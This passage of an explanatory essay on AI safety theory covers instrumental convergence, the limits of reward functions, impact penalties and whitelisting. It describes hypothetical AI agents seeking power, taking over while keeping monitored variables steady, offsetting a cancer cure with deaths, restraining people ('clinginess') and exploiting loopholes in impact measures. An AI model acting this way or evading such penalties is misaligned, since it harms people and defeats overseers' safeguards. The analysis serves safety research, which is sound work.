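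A designer who uses this second feature map is presumably more likely to build a cautious agent than a suicidal one, since designers who reward an agent for being alive or dead will nearly always reward it for being alive. Turner's most general result allows for this, because it starts from any set of plausible objectives, whether or not they have features. It requires that whenever a plausible objective favours the smaller set of outcomes, its swapped versions are plausible too. The result doesn't determine which objectives are plausible, so that judgement has to come from knowledge of designers and their purposes.

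### StarCraft and Minecraft

Turner applied this reasoning to two video games, as thought experiments. In the first, training rewards an agent at the end of a StarCraft II game with a weighted sum of the resources it holds. Only the weights vary, while the opponent's policy and all the details of training stay fixed. In the second, set in Minecraft, the reward depends on how much iron ore and coal is in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point after two in-game days.

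| Weights | StarCraft II | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | Learns nothing and soon loses | Learns nothing |
| All negative | Throws its resources away and doesn't care whether it loses | Does not hoard ore or coal |
| At least one positive | Gathers as much of that resource as it can | Stays alive, if the training is good enough |

Here again, the signs of the weights matter more than their order. If a designer would plausibly give some resource a positive weight, training that works well enough should produce an agent that protects its ability to gather that resource.

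A commenter challenged the middle row, arguing that an agent that starts with a huge stockpile and wants to end with nothing may need to build factories to use it up, and to cripple an opponent who could interfere. Turner agreed that other games could work this way, but thought that a StarCraft II player can get rid of the small starting stock at once. Conclusions about negative weights therefore depend on the particular game. He also conceded that the analysis of the two games had produced nothing that people couldn't have worked out without the theorems.

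### Utilities over whole histories

If an agent's utility can be any function of its complete history of actions and observations, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, if the cleaning robot drives into the same wall forever, it is behaving optimally under a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it drives into the wall at each step, and 0 to all other histories.

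AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits this point to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Coherence arguments hold that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility to avoid certain self-defeating choices, and some people had inferred from them that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Shah replied that the inference fails because every behaviour maximises some utility function, but not every behaviour pursues a goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes his conclusion. But the construction itself is hard to dispute, and it means that an observer who learns only that an agent maximises a utility function over histories learns nothing about what the agent will do.

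Turner's counting gives the same answer. Suppose a robot decides whether to unplug a lamp, then presses a button ten times, choosing red or blue each time. If the lamp has power, it glows in the colour of the button pressed. If not, it stays dark, but the robot's history still includes which buttons it pressed. Suppose also that the utility function assigns a different value to each outcome it distinguishes.

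| What utility may depend on | Outcomes with the lamp unplugged | Outcomes with the lamp plugged in | Share of orderings that favour leaving it plugged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the robot does and sees | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |
| Everything the robot sees | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| What the robot sees at the end | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

With no restriction on utility, exactly as many objectives favour unplugging the lamp as favour leaving it alone, because an objective can reward pressing a dead button in a particular pattern. If utility can't depend on actions, such objectives are excluded, and nearly every ordering favours keeping the lamp's power on. If utility can depend only on the final view, the tendency remains but is much weaker. Turner found the same general pattern for optimal agents in deterministic environments. Instrumental convergence is absent for utilities over actions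 and observations, strong for utilities over observations, and moderate for rewards that depend on the state.

Utilities that ignore actions also belong to the first row, since a function of everything can ignore some of its inputs. But they are a vanishingly small part of that row, so saying that an agent has one of them assumes a lot about its objective, and the prediction comes from that assumption.

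### When the present state is too little

Designers can also restrict an objective too much. Abel and colleagues, who described the two-state task that no reward on the present state could express, give a more practical example. A robot must go all the way round an obstacle in the middle of a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. Any reward based only on its position and moves that makes both circuits optimal also makes it optimal to step back and forth forever without completing either one.

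Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going. A designer can handle this by adding one feature of the history, the direction of the last move, and rewarding the robot for each step that continues in the same direction. The robot can then start in either direction, but it earns less reward if it turns back. This is much simpler than a utility function over whole histories, since the feature has only three values: clockwise, anticlockwise and not yet moving.

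To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expressed the task if it made all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse. They sampled 200 tasks per setting, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no such reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike, as one would expect from the two circuits. Designers don't care about random tasks, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a real project would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment, which a designer with a billion states doesn't have.

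It is easier to write a reward for a single policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state, some reward on states and actions makes that policy optimal. So a designer who is happy with clockwise circuits alone can write a reward that makes them optimal. But agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so Skalse and Abate think a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, which is much harder.

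Two of their results concern features and weights. The first is that if any single reward ranks all policies the same way as an objective that combines several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. Suppose a designer wants the vase to have absolute priority, so that the robot compares policies by how clean they leave the floor only when they are equally good for the vase. Apart from degenerate cases, no weighted sum ranks policies this way, so no single reward does. A very large weight on the vase comes close, but a tiny difference in risk to the vase can still be outweighed by a big enough difference in how clean the floor is.

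The second result, proved by Skalse and Abate, is that ordinary reward functions usually can't express instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Such instructions concern what the robot could do, even if it never does it. Attainable utility also concerns what an agent could do, and it depends on the doors, stairs and obstacles around the agent as well as on its position. A designer therefore can't write "able to get back" once, as a fixed function of the robot's position, and expect it to be right in every house. The goal "be at the start" can stay the same, but the agent has to recalculate its attainable utility in each house.

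### Rewards and the goals that agents acquire

Turner later warned readers against his own argument, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" in a May 2023 note. He objected that he had treated reward functions as if they were the goals of the agents that people train with them.

In many training methods, a reward determines how strongly the training process reinforces what the network just did. Turner and Tadepalli add in a footnote that this affects how the network generalises but does not ensure that it will try to get reward in new situations. For example, if every circle in training was blue, an agent that earned its reward on circles might later head for blue squares.

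The argument about specification still holds despite the warning, because it is about what designers can write down, regardless of what goals the trained agent ends up with. The point about histories also holds, because it doesn't depend on how an agent got its utility function.

The prediction that agents will go right in 2/3 of cases assumes an agent that maximises the reward its designer wrote, and training may not produce one. Turner and Tadepalli instead treat the weights as settings of the training process. They call a process retargetable if, whenever a setting produces agents that choose from the smaller set of outcomes, a suitable change to that setting produces agents that choose from the larger set. In the shape world, suppose that training leads the agent to whichever shape has the highest weight. Two thirds of the orderings then produce agents that go right, whether those agents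 want reward, want circles or just have a habit of turning right. The same tendency appears in agents that aren't optimal, such as those that choose at random among good enough outcomes, and even in agents that minimise utility.

Whether a real training process is retargetable depends on the process. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the reward adds up the items the player holds at the end, with a weight for each kind. The first room has only a key, so by the same counting as before, at least 3/4 of the orderings of four positive weights should favour leaving the room. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the room under any weights, so reordering them cannot change where it ends up. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for exploration, can probably find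 the other items, and the weights would then affect which ones it collects. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, which would make the tendency stronger as AI improves. They reason about these algorithms from published results and report no training runs of their own.

The warning matters less for auxiliary goals, because no agent has to adopt them as its own. An impact measure needs only a good estimate of how well an agent could do at each goal.

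## Measuring impact over billions of chosen variables

Auxiliary goals are one way to measure an agent's impact. An older proposal lists features of the world and penalises an agent for changing the probabilities of those features' values. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a restriction that would hold even for an AI powerful enough to take over the world to make paperclips or filter spam.

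### Comparing the AI on with the AI off

Their agent maximises

$$U=u-\mu R$$

where $u$ is its score on the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They give $u$ an upper limit that the agent can get close to without much difficulty. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing costs nothing, the agent will never accept a penalty above 1 to finish its task. Without a limit on $u$, a big enough success could pay for any amount of damage.

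Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. To make that second world possible, they imagine that the start signal runs along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. An AI has low impact if the future looks much the same given $X$ as given $\neg X$.

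This comparison fails for complete worlds, meaning full histories down to the last particle. A running computer moves electrons, which disturb other particles, and the differences grow with time. A complete world either contains the running AI or it doesn't, so its probability is zero given $X$ or zero given $\neg X$. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then infinite whatever the AI does.

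A penalty on any such difference would forbid every action. It would also penalise an AI for sitting idle, since a world with an idle AI still differs from a world without one. Arbital's reference page *Low impact* points out that when every option carries the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which one the agent picks.

### Dhaka, Io and Shanghai

Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to coarse-grain. They choose a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The world vector $V_w$ contains the values of all these variables in world $w$. Two worlds belong to the same cell if their vectors are equal. (Continuous quantities such as air pressure have to be sorted into ranges first.) The penalty is

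$$R=\max_w\,\bigl|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\bigr|$$

The AI estimates each cell's probability with the AI on and with the AI off, and $R$ is the largest difference between the two estimates across all cells. The world vector is a feature map applied to a whole history instead of a single state.

The measure uses probabilities to deal with chaos. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter picks Alice over Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. The AI has changed who governs, but many other small things could have done the same, and the AI couldn't have predicted the result. Alice's chance of winning is about the same given $X$ and given $\neg X$, so the breakfast adds almost nothing to the penalty.

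Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, as diverse as possible, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Forty yes/no variables produce about 1.1 trillion cells, and each additional variable doubles that number. Armstrong and Levinstein expect an AI to have trouble finding a loophole, because it has to satisfy all the constraints at once.

The variables don't have to be well defined. Designers could define the Shanghai closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, but it would do so whether the AI was on or off, so the comparison still makes sense. A designer who rewards a robot for an intact vase needs a more careful definition, because the robot may find something else that meets it. The closing numbers don't need that care because nobody wants the AI to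 achieve any particular one.

The list must exclude variables closely tied to the AI. If it included the AI's own electricity use, the cells would again separate worlds with a running AI from worlds without one, and even the most harmless action would look like a large change. The electricity use of the surrounding region is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

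Arbital's page argues against relying on a list of important variables, because deciding which variables are important is a complicated question of value. Armstrong and Levinstein partly avoid this question by using a very large number of variables instead of judging which ones matter. Io's rotation can be a useful variable even if nobody cares about Io, as long as an AI that seized control of the solar system would probably disturb it.

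### Testing the largest gap

This defence assumes that a longer list makes the penalty stricter. With the formula as written, a longer list can make it weaker.

Suppose the list has forty independent yes/no variables. With the AI off, each has a 0.6 chance of being "yes". With the AI on, each has a 0.4 chance. The largest gap belongs to the cell in which all forty are "yes", tied with the one in which all forty are "no":

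$$R=0.6^{40}-0.4^{40}\approx 1.3\times 10^{-9}$$

Yet the change is easy to detect. If the AI was equally likely to be on or off, someone who saw the forty values could guess which correctly about 90% of the time. Total variation distance measures how detectable the change is. It is half the sum, over all cells, of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cell in common, and here it is about 0.80.

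$R$ is so small because a long list of uncertain variables makes every cell improbable, and the gap between a cell's two probabilities can't exceed the larger one. $R$ would be large if an AI forced the world into one predictable cell, but small if the AI took over and left the listed variables uncertain.

Raising $\mu$ to about 750 million would make the penalty on the forty changes as large as the full task score, but $R$ would still rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose the list records whether the Shanghai exchange is open, which it certainly would be with the AI off, and the results of thirty fair coin tosses, which stand in for the weather. An AI that closes the exchange and leaves the coins alone gets $R=2^{-30}$. An AI that leaves the exchange open but makes two of the coins land heads gets three times as much, $2^{-28}-2^{-30}$. No choice of $\mu$ can reverse that order. If the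 exchange were the only variable on the list, closing it would give $R=1$.

The table compares $R$ with total variation distance and with a simpler measure, the largest change in the probability of any single variable.

| What the AI changes | $R$ | Total variation | Largest change in one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Forty variables, each from 0.6 to 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.80 | 0.2 |
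| Closes the exchange, leaves thirty coins alone | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the exchange open, fixes two of thirty coins | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A billion variables, each from 0.5 to 0.5001 | practically 0 | 0.998 | 0.0001 |

Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as one option and say that "softer" versions could also work. In an earlier essay, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong added up the gaps over all cells, which gives twice the total variation distance. That version passes the test with forty variables, and adding variables that the AI doesn't affect doesn't change its value.

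The probability of a cell is the expected score on a goal whose score is 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else. So $R$ is the largest change in expected score among these single-cell goals, while total variation distance is the largest change among all goals with scores between 0 and 1. In the example, one goal that reaches the total variation distance is "more than half of the forty variables are yes", whose expected score drops from 0.87 to 0.07. This goal depends on a single feature, a count, and gives the same score of 1 to about 480 billion cells. The maximum norm misses the change because it uses only single-cell goals, which are the coarse-grained version of giving every world state its own value.

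Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures comes close to using auxiliary goals. It takes a large set of utility functions and penalises the AI if learning whether it was on would greatly change the expected value of any of them. They suggest filling the set with functions that resemble what people might care about, then adding others to guard against weaknesses nobody has thought of. However, the measure compares expected utility, not the utility the agent could attain if it tried.

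Total variation distance can't exceed 1, and the last row of the table shows that a billion tiny shifts bring it almost there. If an AI had already caused those shifts, it could kill everyone and the distance would barely rise. A useful distance therefore has to register changes spread over many cells and still let worse changes score higher. None of the three measures does both in all five cases. The largest change in one variable registers the forty shifts and stays well below its maximum after the billion tiny ones. But it reaches that maximum as soon as the exchange closes, so an AI that had closed the exchange could do anything else without raising it. It also ignores damage that consists of many small changes, and it can't detect an AI that changes how variables are related without changing each one's probability.

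In *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact measures, Naiff and Goel (2023) restate the proposal similarly. They take the difference between the actual and baseline value of each feature, find the largest, and average over the uncertainty. The order of these steps matters because, if one draws the actual and baseline worlds independently, at least one of forty uncertain variables will almost always differ between them, even if the AI has changed nothing. In his essay, Armstrong warns against a similar mistake, in which an AI that expects to shift a hurricane, without knowing where to, would count as having a large impact. He recommends estimating the probability for each case before subtracting.

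Any measure based on single variables also needs a common scale for them, and physical size is a bad choice. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realizes its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing all humans would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. They conclude that designers have to specify what matters to people. Choosing the weights therefore requires the judgement that the long list of variables was supposed to avoid.

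### Holding the listed variables steady

Even with a good distance measure, an AI could keep the listed variables where they would have been and change everything else. Armstrong admits in a 2012 essay that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while every country's GDP stayed the same. More plausibly, it could change everything except the instruments that report GDP. Armstrong and Levinstein also grant that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values.

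Armstrong and Levinstein reply that the list should catch the AI earlier, because the AI could not gain that much control without first changing some of a billion unrelated variables. The upper limit on $u$ also helps. Once the AI has made its paperclips, a takeover can add only a little to its score, so even a small risk of a penalty could outweigh the gain. This argument seems right for an AI that would have to build factories or fight a war. But it requires the list to include readings from the period of the takeover, and it assumes that the AI cannot gain power without noticeably changing those readings. Armstrong and Levinstein don't prove this assumption, and they name undiscovered loopholes as a general risk of their approach.

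The penalty can also give an AI a reason to actively hold the variables steady. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI cures cancer and then arranges enough other deaths to keep the annual death statistics constant. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* predicted that such an AI would deploy massive nanotechnology to force the world back onto the path it would otherwise have taken. Another commenter replied that an AI with a score between 0 and 1 can always do nothing, so designers only need a measure that reliably penalizes massive nanotechnology by at least 1. The maximum norm doesn't guarantee this, because its penalty can shrink to a billionth.

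The two also disagreed about chaos. In the first commenter's example, an AI answers a mathematical question, the answer makes a researcher sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then destroys Florida to restore the expected outcome. The second commenter replied that so many other small events affect a hurricane that the sneeze hardly changes its probability, so the AI has nothing to restore. This reply works for unpredictable effects, but a third participant described an answer that completes a proof, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. A capable AI might foresee all that and have a reason to prevent it.

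Armstrong and Levinstein have a partial solution for effects that people want. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. Let $A$ be the announcement, a year later, that the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty then compares worlds only where $A$ holds:

$$R=\max_w\,\bigl|P(V_w\mid X,A)-P(V_w\mid\neg X,A)\bigr|$$

Without the AI, $A$ has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The AI makes it much more likely but isn't penalized for that, as long as the world otherwise resembles one in which the owners got lucky. One could use the same method to compare a world in which the AI cured cancer with one in which people found the cure by luck. Fewer people would die in both, so the AI would have no reason to cause other deaths to offset the lives saved. However, the penalty no longer restricts the content of the AI's advice, which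 Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge could be very dangerous.

They also doubt that designers can find $\mu$ by trial. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But the AI might do nothing through a million reductions and then choose a dangerous plan at the next one.

### The cost of agreeing over many states

A measure defined over so many cells is also hard to check. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies the related problem of how much information people and AI systems must exchange to agree on what is good.

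Nayebi's model has $M$ objectives, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1 to every state of its task. Each task has a finite number of states, $D$. $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs about which state they are in, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most $\epsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$. Nayebi first assumes that the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, reasoning that real agents will find agreement at least as hard.

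His general lower bound on the communication required is

$$\Omega\bigl(M\,N^2\log(1/\epsilon)\bigr)\ \text{bits}$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. It is a worst-case result: for some objectives and some starting beliefs, no method of communicating can do better. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should look for small sets of objectives that people can agree on. (His own candidate is a set meant to keep AI systems open to human correction.) But the bound grows only in proportion to $M$, so the conclusion depends on human values amounting to an enormous number of separate objectives, such as one for every state.

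The number of states doesn't appear in this bound. It enters because the agents start with different beliefs. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: two agents with the same initial beliefs need only about $1/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ messages to agree, however many states there are. Agents with different initial beliefs can first work towards shared ones. For a class of methods that do this, and in which no single bit can change anyone's beliefs too abruptly, Nayebi proves a lower bound of

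$$\Omega\bigl(M\,N^2\,[D\nu+\log(1/\epsilon)]\bigr)\ \text{bits}$$

where $\nu$, between 0 and 1, measures how far apart the beliefs are at the start. He also gives a method whose cost grows in proportion to $D$, so for this class the dependence on the number of states is real.

### Rare states and targeted oversight

Real agents have limited computing power and often learn by sampling. Nayebi shows that agents who learn about each other's beliefs from samples may need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before they send their first message. In his "needle in a haystack" case, the beliefs differ by only about $e^{-D}$, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states $D$. He infers that finite samples will systematically cover too few of the states that are rare and very bad.

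If a household robot makes a fatal mistake once in a million runs, a million random test runs have a 37% chance of missing it. About three million are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once. But if the mistake happens only when the robot carries something heavy near a staircase, which it does in one run out of 10,000, then the mistake happens in one out of a hundred of those runs, so testing 300 of them gives the same 95% chance. This is why Nayebi wants oversight to concentrate on "safety-critical slices" of the state space instead of covering it evenly. He suggests searching for failures deliberately and setting separate error limits for each slice.

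Nayebi goes further and says that reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The sampling result seems too weak to support that claim. It shows that testers can miss a state, but not that an agent will find and exploit it. Also, scores in the model never exceed 1, so a state with probability $e^{-D}$ barely changes any agent's expected score. Two agents could overlook it and still agree to within $\epsilon$. The argument for targeted oversight is most convincing when one rare outcome is far worse than any ordinary one, as human extinction would be. An average of scores between 0 and 1 represents such an outcome badly, and he leaves for future work whether agents could agree more efficiently on specific measures of risk.

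Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is a single objective, so it avoids the difficulty of handling many objectives, but the number of states still affects it. A billion yes/no variables produce $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ cells. Armstrong and Levinstein count this as an advantage because it makes loopholes hard to find. They also don't ask people to agree on a value for each cell, since the AI estimates $R$ itself. But checking the AI's estimate by sampling is hard even with forty variables. Suppose a checker simulates a million futures with the AI on and a million with it off. Some cell will almost certainly come up in one set and not in the other, and that alone produces an apparent gap of at least one in a million. This is about 750 times the true $R$ in the forty-variable example, and it would appear even if the AI had changed nothing.

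Checking one variable at a time takes far less computation. By a standard statistical bound, about 126,000 simulated futures of each kind are enough to estimate all billion probabilities to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that every estimate is that accurate. The number of futures needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, so a longer list requires few extra simulations. This method can still miss rare disasters. If an AI raised the chance of human extinction from zero to one in a thousand, that variable would change by only a tenth of the permitted error. To detect the change, the checker would have to simulate many more of the futures in which extinction is likely, which requires knowing in advance which futures those are.

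## Whitelisting: measuring impact as changes to objects

Armstrong and Levinstein's list contains variables that an AI should leave undisturbed, so it doesn't directly protect anything missing from it. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed instead that designers list the few changes an agent may make to objects and penalise every other change. He called this whitelisting. If a designer forgets about vases, the robot is still penalised for breaking one, because that change is not on the list.

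### From beliefs to a penalty

The agent first divides what it observes into objects. For each object, it keeps a probability for every class the object might belong to, such as vase, bowl or shards. When the agent acts and looks again, some classes lose probability and others gain it. The agent pays a penalty in proportion to the amount that moved, except for moves between pairs of classes on the whitelist. Turner describes the penalty in words, and one way to write it is

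$$\text{Penalty}_W(s,s')=\lambda\sum_i\ \sum_{(a\to b)\notin W} m_i(a\to b)$$

where $m_i(a\to b)$ is the amount of probability that moves from class $a$ to class $b$ for object $i$, $W$ is the whitelist, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. (If several classes lose probability while several others gain it, the designer also needs a rule for matching losses with gains.) The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus this penalty:

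$$\bar R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-\text{Penalty}_W(s,s')$$

Suppose the cleaning robot bumps into the vase and looks at it again.

| Class | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Shards | 0.05 | 0.85 | +0.80 |
| Bowl | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards". Unless that pair is on the list, the penalty is $0.8\lambda$. In the living room with the dirty floor, the short route earned 1.60 more than the long one but broke the vase at step 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty discounted to the start is $0.9^3\times 0.8\lambda\approx 0.58\lambda$, so the robot takes the long route if $\lambda$ is above about 2.74. This threshold depends on the length of the detour, as the weight on an intact vase did, but with whitelisting the designer doesn't have to think of vases.

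Each pair on the list has a direction. A designer can permit "shards → vase", so that a robot may glue a vase back together, without permitting the reverse. An ordinary distance between states can't make this distinction, because it is the same in both directions.

Summing the penalty over objects also avoids a fault in Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum over cells. With an empty whitelist and $\lambda=1$, the penalty for each object is the total variation distance between the old and new beliefs about it. Forty objects that each shift by 0.2 give a penalty of 8, and a forty-first adds another 0.2, so the penalty doesn't vanish or hit a ceiling when many things change. However, the sum treats all objects as equally important. If an object is certain to have changed from "vase" to "shards", the penalty is $\lambda$, the same as for a certain change from "living person" to "corpse". To penalize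 the death more, designers have to weight the pairs, which again requires a judgement about what matters to people.

### Learning the list from examples

In Turner's proposal, the supervisor shows the agent a few videos of acceptable behaviour, and the class changes in the videos go on the list. A video of someone cooking might add "egg → omelette" and "dirty plate → clean plate". If the cook doesn't drop anything, "plate → shards" stays off the list.

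The list should carry over to rooms the agent has never seen, because its entries are defined by classes, not by rooms, positions or individual objects. Twenty classes give 380 possible entries, however many objects a room contains, but thirty yes/no facts about one room give more than $10^{18}$ pairs of complete states.

Turner argues that an incomplete list leads to missed opportunities, not unsafe behaviour. An agent that notices the same unlisted change blocking many good plans could ask a person for permission to add it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a similar default for AI agents that use software tools. Each call gets the classification of its tool's broadest effect unless it matches a narrowly defined safe form. A database command doesn't qualify just because it starts with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, since it may call functions that do more than read.

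But missing an opportunity can also be harmful. If "window → broken glass" is not on the list, whitelisting penalizes a robot for smashing a window to get someone out of a burning room.

The default can also block shortcuts that a designer didn't foresee. Turner imagines an agent that has to find the shortest path of blue tiles and has a can of blue paint. An ordinary agent may learn to paint red tiles blue, but a whitelisted one would incur a penalty for each tile it painted.

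Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a related method in 2018, which *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) classifies as a constraint on the agent's actions. Their agent may change the features of the state that are on its whitelist, and can ask a person about a few others. In the comments on his post, Turner granted that their agent is guaranteed to obey its list, whereas his will break a vase for a large enough reward. But he objected that their designers must list every feature, and asked how a robot outside a toy environment would decide whether a door that is slightly ajar counts as open. His own agent also needs a recogniser to decide this, although it can at least give "open" a probability of 0.5.

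### The gridworld test

Turner tried the penalty in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of at most five squares by five. He compared two agents that used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error. Both earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and neither received an explicit penalty for breaking objects, but one had the whitelist. The simulation drew its confidence in each object's true class from a normal distribution instead of using a real recogniser. The distribution had a mean of 0.8, and Turner varied its standard deviation from 0 to 0.175.

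The plain agent broke more than 80 objects over the 100 levels and always reached the goal. The whitelisted agent finished every level without a side effect when the noise was moderate. As the noise increased, it still broke almost nothing but failed more levels, up to 10 out of 100.

The plain agent had no reason to avoid the objects, so it was an easy baseline to beat. *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (2019) says that almost anything presented as an impact measure will pass the vase test. The simulation also supplied the objects and their classes, so the results show that the penalty can redirect an agent with a modest loss in task performance, but not that a robot could find the right objects in a camera image.

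Turner points out a loophole in the way he handled noise. He reduces the agent's penalty for a shift in belief that sensor noise could explain. If the probability of "vase" falls by 0.01 at each of 80 steps, every shift looks like noise, and the agent receives little or no penalty for a broken vase. Turner expects the problem to disappear for sufficiently advanced systems, because an agent with no noise in its beliefs wouldn't need the reduction.

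### Clinginess

The basic penalty applies to every unlisted change, whoever causes it. If a child knocks over the vase, the robot receives the same penalty as if it had done so itself. It therefore has a reason to lock up the vase or the child. Turner calls an agent clingy when it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. He thought the easiest plan for such an agent might be to put the relevant objects into some kind of protected stasis and then do its task.

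Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, called this the most damning of the failures Turner had listed. He argued that a safeguard should not spoil an AI system that was already aligned, meaning one whose goals were already right. Whitelisting would spoil such a system because it adds a new goal of reducing everyone's impact. In the extreme case, Demski wrote, the system might try to control everything within reach to install impact-reducing measures everywhere.

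One fix is to penalize the robot only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing. If the child would have broken the vase anyway, the robot gets no penalty. But people react to what robots do. Suppose the robot moves the vase to a lower shelf and the child, who couldn't reach it before, decides to smash it. The vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing, so the robot gets a penalty for the child's decision and still has a reason to restrain the child.

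Turner then designed a comparison that does not count the effects of people's reactions against the robot. This removes the reason to restrain the child, but it also lets the robot break vases without penalty by getting the child to do it. He could not find a way to distinguish a robot that forces someone to break a vase at gunpoint from one that does something harmless before a person breaks a vase for their own reasons, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. A list of object classes does not supply that value judgment.

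Delayed effects cause further trouble. Demski noted that a penalty on immediate effects would not penalize the robot for vases that fall over after it has finished. In another researcher's example, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will break it a few steps later. Leaving "vase near belt → vase on belt" off the whitelist would penalize this, but in a vase factory, moving vases onto the belt may be the agent's job.

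Counting long-term effects makes the agent clingy again. Turner considers an agent with "sick → healthy" on its whitelist and sick people who will die unless it cures them. The cured people would go on to break things, so a clingy agent would probably put them in stasis after curing them. This weakens his original claim that whitelisting avoids the kind of offsetting in Arbital's cancer example. A commenter had similarly doubted the claim because the whitelist would have to include all the important long-term consequences of success.

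Turner still thought that whitelisting came close to what designers want in an environment with only one agent. The cleaning robot shares its living room with people, so its environment has more than one agent.

### Dependence on the recogniser

The penalty measures changes in the agent's beliefs, which can change when the world does not. Suppose that at dusk the robot gives an object a 0.6 chance of being a vase and a 0.4 chance of being a bowl. It moves closer and raises the chance of a vase to 0.95. This shifts 0.35 of probability from "bowl" to "vase", and the robot is penalized unless the list permits bowls to become vases. Demski pointed out that such a penalty can reward an agent for learning as little as possible.

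An agent that doesn't understand that objects persist out of sight could make the reverse mistake. It could start to break a vase, look away, and take the shards for a new object when it looks back, so it would have no record of the vase becoming shards. Turner suggests that modern tracking software would help, but the agent also has to understand that objects continue to affect each other when it isn't looking.

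Even accurate beliefs depend on which classes the agent uses. In Turner's example, an agent's whitelist does not permit "floor → tiles", which discourages the agent from breaking up a tiled floor. If the agent later comes to see the floor as a collection of tiles, removing them no longer changes any object's class, so the agent incurs no penalty for the same damage. This is a small ontological crisis of the kind de Blanc described, and Turner knew of no general way to guarantee that a whitelist keeps its meaning through one.

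Classes can also be too narrow to generalise from. To permit repainting a tile from any of ten colours to any other, a supervisor needs 90 entries, and a few videos will not show them all. A commenter asked how an agent could infer the missing entries without also wrongly inferring that a traffic light may change from green straight to red because it may change from red to green. Turner conceded that he saw no reasonable way to generalise here, though he wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

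The list also omits relevant context. Turner holds that if people accept a change from $a$ to $b$ and one from $b$ to $c$, they should accept a change from $a$ to $c$ over time. Suppose one video shows a carpenter taking apart a ruined table for planks, and another shows someone burning planks. Under Turner's rule, a whitelist learned from both videos would permit a robot to burn the dining table. The changes in the videos were acceptable because of facts that the class names leave out, such as the condition of the table.

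### Whitelisting without classes

Turner regarded classes as a rough approximation and proposed a second version that drops them. A neural network can represent each object as a point in a latent space, a space of relatively few dimensions in which, ideally, similar objects lie close together. The supervisor's videos now supply pairs of points, one for how an object started and one for how it ended. The agent compares each change it makes, from $z_1$ to $z_2$, with the closest permitted change:

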